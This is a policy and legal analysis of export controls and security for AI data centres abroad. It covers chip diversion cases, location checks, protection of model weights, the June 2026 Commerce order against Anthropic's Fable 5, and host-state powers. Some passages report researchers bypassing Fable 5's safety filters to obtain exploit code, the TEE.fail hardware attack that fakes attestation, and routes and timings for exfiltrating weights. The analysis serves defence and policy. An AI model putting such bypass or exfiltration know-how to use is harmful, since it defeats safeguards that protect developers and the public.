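BIS can cut off a foreign company's supplies even when no American operator is involved. On 23 November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A committee of officials from several departments made the decision without the usual public notice and comment.

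The standard of proof for a listing is low, which lets BIS act before it can prove a case but makes a listing poor evidence of what a company did. The committee cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, meaning the movement of chips to prohibited users or uses, but did not find that any of them had diverted a chip. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and promises to use every legal avenue.

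BIS can also stop a seller more quickly, without writing a public rule, by sending it an is-informed letter that requires a licence for a named item, recipient or activity. Sellers sometimes act before BIS orders them to, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025.

These measures affect only future deliveries. A blacklisted owner loses access to new chips, spare parts and controlled software, but the chips it already has will run until they break or become obsolete, which may take years. It may also try to buy through a new company. For now, though, few AI data centres can do without American suppliers. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

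### Threats against the host state

In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned governments that it is watching for countries that "tolerate evasion". It will consider restricting imports from these countries, requiring new licences for advanced chips or downgrading their status in the export control system. It may also blacklist foreigners involved in evasion or temporarily ban exports to them.

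The United States can threaten tighter export controls to get the host's police involved when BIS cannot send its own officers. The threat should work best on governments with something to lose, such as the UAE, which gained favourable status only in July 2026. But a new licence requirement for a whole country would also delay chips for its honest companies and perhaps for American cloud companies that have built there. Host governments that know this may doubt that the United States will follow through, especially if they are important military partners.

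### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could reduce the need for visits. In the most ambitious version, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip time. Suppose the server is in Dubai and the example campus is in Abu Dhabi. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Dubai. It cannot be in Shenzhen, nearly 6,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take about 40 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

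A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is nearby, but cannot by itself confirm that someone has moved it. It also fails if a thief extracts the secret key and answers from a computer near the server.

Checking a chip's location is hard in Southeast Asia because the borders are so close. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within one millisecond could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam, so a single server there would not be enough to establish which country the chip was in. Location checks also would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip over the internet, because the chip stays where it should be.

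The United States does not yet require such checks. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 and that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill in November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China for inclusion in the defence bill, but it does not name them.

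The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose the mechanism, and "periodic on-site audits" would be enough, so the Act might not lead to electronic checks at all. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the site has time to prepare. The criticism is fair, and the problem would be worse if American officials carried out the audits, because they would need the host state's consent.

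The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's requirements for electronic checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

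Foreign governments' objections to location tracking may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A friendly host could have similar worries, since the chips may serve its ministries or army, and a system that reports their location might later be extended to switch them off. The location data could itself be sensitive in the Gulf, where drones have already hit data centres.

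A host could also object on legal grounds. A check that Nvidia runs as a term of sale looks like an ordinary arrangement between a company and its customer, but if American officials query the chips directly, the host might call it enforcement on its territory without consent. International law has no settled answer to this, so the two governments would be sensible to include the checks in an agreement.

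### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how far the United States can enforce its terms alone. Megaspeed is a large buyer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, which it could do within the United States. It needed help to see Megaspeed's premises, and in June American agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, the chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*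 (2026).

In Indonesia, US authorities depended entirely on the local police. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an anonymous senior Indonesian official who said police had searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no AI chips. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. A day later, the national police chief confirmed the FBI's request but denied that any search had taken place, according to *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed* (Yunizar, 2026).

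Most of what the public knows about the case is therefore still allegation:

| Claim | Who made it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's chips went to China through Indonesia | An anonymous Indonesian official, in Soeriaatmadja's report | Unproven; Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no charges against it are known |
| Indonesian police found racks without chips | The same official | The police chief denies that a search took place, in Yunizar's report |
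| Alice Huang committed offences linked to false declarations about server purchases | Singapore police investigated this suspicion | Police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | The US committee behind the Entity List | A formal decision about risk, with no finding that diversion occurred |

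If the police chief is right, Indonesian police still had not searched the site more than a year after the American visit in Singapore. Servers can leave a country in a day. The blacklisting was the only major step the United States could complete without anyone's permission, and it came 17 months after that visit.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that Singapore did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" for evading American controls, as Bot Mutiny reports.

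### Offences under the host state's own law

Host police and prosecutors normally need an offence under their own law. In a separate case about servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, Singapore added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people in July 2026 and charged four companies, according to *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026).

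Fraud is a natural charge if a buyer lied to a supplier about where the servers would go, because Singapore's prosecutors then do not have to prove a breach of the EAR. But fraud requires deception, so if the supplier knew the real destination and sold the servers anyway, prosecutors would need another offence, even though the sale may have breached the EAR.

Malaysia has gone further and created its own control. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting advanced AI chips of American origin through Malaysia needed a Malaysian permit. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that an item will be misused, even if the item is unlisted. Malaysian customs officers can therefore stop a suspicious shipment under Malaysian law, which American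 officials cannot do at a Malaysian port.

Malaysia's permit rule did not spare the country from the American licence requirement in November 2026, so other governments may wonder what they would gain by copying the rule. It also applies only to chips that cross the border. If a data centre owner in Johor rents chips to a Chinese company over the internet, the chips stay in Malaysia, and the rule gives the Malaysian police no reason to inspect the site.

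## Who controls model weights stored abroad

On 19 November 2026 BIS ended the American export control on model weights, so a developer can normally send its weights to Abu Dhabi without a licence even when the chips that run them need one. On the example campus, a host-state company owns the disks that store the developer's weights, and an American operator runs the servers that contain those disks. The developer has legal rights in the weights, but whether anyone else can use them depends mostly on who can read the disks and the servers' memory.

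### Rights in the file

A model's developer has legal claims against people who take or misuse its weights, and the strongest come from trade secret law. The weights are a list of numbers, and nobody owns them in the way that the data centre's owner owns its chips.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights easily meet the first condition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they are "valuable intellectual property" because competitors can often look up or reverse-engineer the rest of a model more easily than they can train new weights.

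The second half depends on the developer's precautions. Courts compare these with the value of the secret and the risk to it, though they do not require perfect security. Both the value and the risk are high for a leading model stored abroad. A judge would probably expect encryption, access limited to a few people, logs of what they did, and confidentiality agreements with the operator and its contractors. If the developer left a readable copy on a server that the owner's maintenance crew could open, a thief could argue that the weights were never legally a secret.

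The Act covers theft abroad only if the thief is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone acted in the United States to further the theft. If a host-state technician copies the weights for a host-state company, the developer will probably have to sue under the host's law. Members of the World Trade Organization, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, must protect trade secrets under a similar test, so the developer should have a law to sue under. It is less certain that a local court would enforce that law quickly against a company with government connections.

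Trade secret protection also fails once the weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. A developer can sue the person who leaked the weights, but has a much weaker claim against the thousands of people who copy them later.

Copyright would help against those strangers, and Meta did assert it against a tool for downloading the leaked file. But it is doubtful whether weights qualify. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity, however much the work cost to make. Engineers choose the training data and the settings, but an optimisation algorithm sets the numbers. A developer could argue that the engineers' choices are creative enough, or that weights are part of a computer program. Neither argument is hopeless, though it would be rash to rely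 on them for an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. (Whether weights can themselves be infringing copies of the works used to train them is a separate question for the host's courts.)

Contracts fill some of the gaps. The operator can promise to keep its staff away from the weights, report any break-in and erase the weights when the lease ends. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and on the example campus the owner of the disks may have signed nothing with the developer. If the owner goes bankrupt, its creditors could claim the servers with the weights still on them. The developer should therefore get the owner's written agreement that the weights are not part of the equipment and that nobody may remove a disk before erasing it.

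### Serving a model and handing over the file

A bank in Dubai can use a model without receiving its weights. The developer runs the model on rented servers and sells the bank access as a service. The bank sends questions and receives answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. If the bank breaks the terms of use, the developer can close its account the same day.

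Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The cloud company may run the weights itself under a licence, so the developer has to trust it to apply the same limits and to switch the model off when asked.

Handing over the weights file is a much bigger step, because a ministry with its own copy and its own chips can run the model without an internet connection, remove its safeguards by further training and keep using it after the contract ends. The developer can sue but can no longer turn the model off. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control over everyone who downloads them.

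These arrangements can look alike from outside, because under each the host state can truthfully say that a leading American model runs in its territory. A host that wants a model it can rely on in a crisis should ask which arrangement it is buying.

### How thieves could take the weights

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input, including interviews, from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against the most capable states, and that sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable.

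A thief who has broken in still has to get the weights out. IAPS lists three routes: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels, which hide data in something that looks harmless. Leading models' weights take up terabytes, which makes them easier to protect than most secrets. A transfer that large is hard to hide, and nobody can memorise the weights, as an engineer could a training method, or read them out over the telephone.

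A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief who accepts slightly worse answers can halve that by storing each weight in half a byte. A 72-chip GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of memory, so one rack can hold the whole model, and a campus with 486 racks may hold hundreds of copies.

Attackers can also target the hardware. In a side-channel attack, they measure a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that independent researchers can't easily check because chip designs are secret. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a cable, cooling unit or power system before it reaches the site.

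Physical access makes all of this easier, and many people have it. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer may unknowingly share a building with a Chinese company, because landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term local contractors often swap out servers, so a spy could take such a job and replace a part with one that sends information elsewhere.

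Shah and Feldman give no example of weights being stolen this way. Their warning fits smaller sites in Southeast Asia better than Stargate UAE, because the largest campuses often have only a few tenants, whom the operator knows. But even on a campus with one tenant, the guards, electricians and cooling engineers are not the tenant's employees.

### Keeping the file unreadable

A developer that cannot control the building can try to make the weights useless to anyone inside it. The first precaution is to encrypt the file before it leaves the United States and keep it encrypted on the campus's disks (encryption at rest), so that a thief who steals a disk gets only unreadable data.

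When model weights are encrypted, access to them depends on who controls the key. Cloud companies usually keep master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. If the data centre's operator owns the module, it can decrypt the weights, and anyone who can give the operator orders can make it do so. The developer can instead keep the master key in its own module in the United States and send a temporary key to each server that needs one, so that the operator has no master key to lose or surrender.

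But a chip cannot compute with encrypted weights in the ordinary way. The server has to decrypt them into memory, where an administrator with full control of the machine could normally read them. Confidential computing tries to prevent this. Nvidia's recent AI chips and the processors beside them can create a protected area that the server's own operating system cannot read. Before the developer sends a key, the hardware has to prove that this protection is on:

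1. The server computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Its hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key server in the United States checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the decryption key straight into the protected area.

This works well against hackers and curious administrators, but much less well against someone who can physically tamper with the server. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its motherboard and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected.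 The developer's key server would then send the attacker the decryption key, even though the master key never left the United States. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks, which a host government could carry out.

Because the weights file is so large, the developer can also protect it by limiting outgoing traffic. An unrestricted line of 10 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte out of the building in 13 minutes. Answers to users need far less bandwidth. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, a 72-chip rack needs to send only 0.3 megabytes a second. If the developer blocks all other traffic and a thief hides stolen data in 1% of that stream, getting a terabyte out of one rack takes about 11 years. A thief who controls all 486 racks needs about eight days.

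The limit therefore works much better against someone who has broken into a few machines than against the operator, which runs the network and can probably remove the limit. It also does not stop a person who copies readable weights onto a drive and walks out with it.

The last precaution is remote deletion. The fastest way to delete hundreds of encrypted copies is to destroy the key, which makes them all unreadable at once. The developer must also clear the readable copies in the servers' memory, which requires a working connection. A host government that wants the weights would presumably cut the connection first. To prepare for this, the developer can use keys that expire after, say, 12 hours unless its key server renews them, and program the servers to erase their memory when the keys expire. A long network fault would then also take the service down.

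If police unplug a server to seize it, the unencrypted copy of the weights in its memory is lost, which helps protect the developer. A government that wanted the weights would keep the server running and have specialists try to copy them on site.

| Precaution | Outside thief | Operator | Insider acting alone | Host government on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Stops theft of a disk, but not a break-in to a running server | No use if the operator holds the keys | Stops staff who cannot use the keys | Makes unplugged servers useless |
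| Keys held by the developer at home | A break-in at the operator yields no master key | Cannot open stored copies | Stops the operator's staff, but not the developer's own key managers | The operator has no master key to surrender |
| Confidential computing | Blocks most attacks through software | Keeps administrators out of the memory | Keeps administrators out of the memory | Weak against specialists with time and equipment |
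| Limits on outgoing traffic | Can slow copying from minutes to years | Weak, because the operator runs the network | Useful, except against a drive in a pocket | No use against people who carry hardware out |
| Remote deletion | Helps only before the thief has a readable copy | Works while the servers obey the developer | Helps only before the insider has a readable copy | Fails once the connection is cut, unless keys expire |

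A developer that uses all five can reasonably expect to stop an ordinary criminal and most dishonest employees. If a host government controls the building for weeks, the measures make theft slower and harder.

### The export control that nobody enforced

The United States once planned to decide which precautions a foreign site needed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List as a new item, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control covered closed models, whose weights the developer has not published, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied.

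The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was controlling model weights as well as chips because thieves who take weights out of a data centre can copy them and send them anywhere immediately. BIS also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore wanted the most advanced American weights to leave the country only under strict security conditions, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved companies. According to Shah and Feldman, one condition was to keep the weights on different servers from those holding other companies' data.

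The rule did not restrict open-weight models and put no new limits on using a model through an API. BIS was trying to control where the weights were stored, and it expected foreigners to keep using the models.

The control would also have covered some weights that had never been in the United States because, as King & Spalding note, it extended to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. The example campus could have produced such weights. At 16-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed, its 35,000 GB300 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 33 days. If the host-state owner had trained its own closed model for five weeks, it might have needed American permission to send the weights to a neighbouring country. BIS was also worried about training done in the United States for foreign companies. Faegre Drinker's *US Department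 of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning to American cloud companies about customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign firms and want the finished weights transferred to them.

No developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS gave up enforcement two days before that deadline. The control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the classification that November.

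The EAR's general rules, such as those on military uses and blacklisted recipients, still apply to American weights. But no published rule now sets a computing threshold above which a developer needs a licence to store its model in the Gulf, or specifies how the developer must guard it there.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

While 4E091 went unused, the Commerce Department found a much faster way to control a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous requests.

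Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had until then used these private notices mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick required a licence to export, reexport or transfer either of two Anthropic models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top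 AI models*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

"Foreign person" covers anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident of the United States. Neither a French tourist in New York nor an Indian engineer at Anthropic's offices could use Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company was affected immediately, because many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

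Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, received the last answer shortly before 10 p.m. in Washington. Commerce had got a commercial product withdrawn worldwide in less than five hours by sending a letter to one American company, without help from a foreign government or sending anyone to a data centre.

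Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald based on a copy of the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a more specific account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after Anthropic refused.

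Anthropic called the flaw minor. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. When Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit.

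These tests come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On the published evidence, the flaw does not seem to justify a worldwide ban, though officials may have had other information.

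Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These events do not prove retaliation, but they made it harder for foreign customers to see the order as a technical decision.

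Commerce relaxed the control in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide.

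In return for the lifting of export controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company also agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

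### Is access to a model an export?

According to most of the published legal analysis, a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 probably does not receive an export, contrary to what Lutnick assumed in his order. The deemed export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and the user gets an answer without seeing the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed case against the government. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If giving someone a complete program as object code is not a deemed export, using a program to answer their questions can hardly be one.

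BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 on rented computing power supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds an opinion from 2011 and applies all three to cloud software, whose remote use is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. The vote is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has.

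The government's best replies concern what users can extract from a model. One is that a company can distil a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and does not reveal its weights. Because it takes so many questions, it would be a better reason to restrict suspicious bulk users than to cut off every foreigner.

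Rozenshtein suggests a stronger theory. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer may be controlled technology, and it certainly reaches the user. On this theory, only the dangerous answers need a licence. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

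The breadth of Commerce's order was also a legal problem. One of the two provisions it cited, § 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Emiratis. The other lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Mayer Brown accepted that fears about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

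Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to block. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have adopted the broad theory in a published rule when it restricted remote access to computing power in November, but it attached the licence requirement to the delivery or transfer of chips instead. This is weak evidence that its lawyers preferred not to base a lasting rule on access alone.

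The doubts help a developer's customers more than its foreign sites. Copying readable weights from California to Abu Dhabi is an export on any reading of the law, because the weights themselves are sent abroad. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that direct access to them is probably a release. If Lutnick had confined the order to the weights, it would have been much easier to defend in court and would still have stopped Anthropic from sending them to a new foreign data centre.

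Since 2016 the EAR have not counted sending or storing properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, provided that no third party receives the means to decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed state. An encrypted backup of the weights in Abu Dhabi would probably qualify, but a running copy probably would not, because the servers have to decrypt it. The developer could argue that confidential computing keeps the operator's engineers from reading the weights, so no foreigner has received the technology. That argument is reasonable, but BIS has not endorsed it.

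### What a developer has to assume

A developer that moves its newest model onto the example campus should assume that the host government could eventually copy the weights if it took over the site and had time to work on the servers while they were running. The developer may accept this risk if the host state is friendly and would lose much by stealing the weights. A more cautious developer could keep its newest model at home for the first few months and send the previous one abroad, since stolen weights lose value as better models appear. IAPS notes that security is cheaper to build in than to add later, so the developer should settle its security requirements before the owner orders the servers.

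It should also assume that the US government can stop the service within hours, even without a published rule on weights. In July 2026 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. Kessler has also warned that BIS still has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Later in July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

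Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well because it could not tell users apart by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer could also prepare to switch off one site or one country at a time. It could keep an older model ready as a substitute, as Anthropic did when it directed Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8. Its lease should settle who pays for racks left idle while an order is in force. A dispute about whether the order was lawful would take months, and few companies would risk prosecution by defying it in the meantime.

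The safest place for the keys depends on which government the developer is more worried about. Keeping them in the United States makes it harder for the host government to take the weights, but it also lets an American order to the developer's head office make every copy on the campus unusable. In June, European and other allied officials were already complaining about depending on decisions made in Washington, Semafor reported. A host state with the same worry may ask for a copy of the weights along with the keys. If the developer agrees, the host can keep the model running despite an American order, and the developer can no longer switch it off.

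## What the host state can do to a site on its territory

The host state can cut the example campus's power, search its server hall or take the site from its owner, and no other government may lawfully send officers to stop it. The building is the easiest part of the site for the state to control, and the model weights are the hardest. Police can seize a disk, but they can't read an encrypted model on it if the only people with the key are in California.

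The table runs from the most routine power to the most drastic, with one example of a legal basis for each.

| Power | Example | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, power and water permits | Dutch planning ban on very large data centres, 2022 | The building, and the chips once they lack electricity |
| Inspection | Saudi Data Center Services Regulations, 2023 | The building and its equipment |
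| Data localisation | UAE Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, on health data | Customer data, and rarely the weights |
| Search and seizure | Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act 1997, section 10 | Chips, disks and any readable copy of the weights |
| Orders to disclose data or help | Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 249 | Data and weights, if the recipient can decrypt them |
| Emergency direction | Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018, section 23 | The running of the site, including the chips |
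| Control of a company | Dutch inquiry proceedings, used against Nexperia in 2025 | Whatever the company owns or can give orders about |
| Expropriation | Article 21 of the UAE Constitution | The building, the chips and perhaps rights in the local copy of the weights |

### Permits, power and water

Officials can block a data centre before it is built. In February 2022 the Dutch government banned new data centres of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts in most of the country for nine months while it worked on permanent rules. In 2024 a committee in the Malaysian state of Johor rejected nearly 30% of the data centre applications it considered, partly to protect water and electricity supplies.

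A host state can impose large costs on a site just by delaying it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt American AI data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late costs it $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Data centres wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and just under three in Malaysia. A large part of the United Arab Emirates' appeal to developers is that officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first, but they can presumably also tell the utilities to serve a particular site last.

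The state may also have influence as a landlord. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) states that most Gulf data centres stand on land that the company holds under a long-term right of use. If a state body granted that right, it can rely on the contract as well as its public powers.

### Inspections and data rules

Data centre operators in Saudi Arabia must register with the telecommunications regulator. Hajjaji notes that such regimes can involve regular cybersecurity audits, reports on power use and minimum standards of physical security. A regulator can use the power figures to estimate how many chips are running, but it can't tell what they are computing. An ordinary audit doesn't entitle it to a copy of a tenant's model.

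Data-localisation rules require companies to keep certain data in the country. In the Gulf they mostly concern health, financial and government records. The UAE's health data law, for example, bans sending patient information abroad unless a ministerial exception applies. If a hospital in Abu Dhabi uses a model on the example campus, its records have to stay in the UAE, but the developer can still delete its weights or move them home.

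The position is less clear if the developer trains the model further on the hospital's records. Models memorise some of their training data, so a regulator could argue that the new weights contain patient information and must stay too. Removing patients' identities before training would be safer.

### Searches and orders to help

In a criminal investigation, the police have much broader powers. Under Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act, a magistrate can authorise a police inspector to enter a building by force and seize evidence. The inspector can act without a warrant if waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the search.

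Seizing a whole AI data centre would be a big removal job. The example campus has 486 racks, each of which holds 72 GB300 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and is piped into the building's cooling system. Police who want evidence are more likely to take disks and logs, or to seal the hall and bring in specialists. Sealing the hall also cuts off every other customer whose work runs there.

Section 249 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act entitles officers conducting a search under the Act to passwords, decryption codes and anything else they need to understand the data. Engineers without the keys can't comply, but they may have trouble convincing the officer that they don't have them.

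Some states can also order a company to build a means of access to data it holds. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows ministers to issue secret "technical capability notices" for this purpose. In early 2025 the British government reportedly used one to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple could not read. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain instead. A developer could likewise withdraw its model from the host state, provided it can still delete the copies there.

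### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In an emergency, a minister may be able to tell a company how to run its business. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, for instance, lets the minister order measures against a serious and imminent cyber threat to essential services or national security. The Netherlands recently tested how far such powers go against a foreign owner, though the company makes chips and doesn't run data centres.

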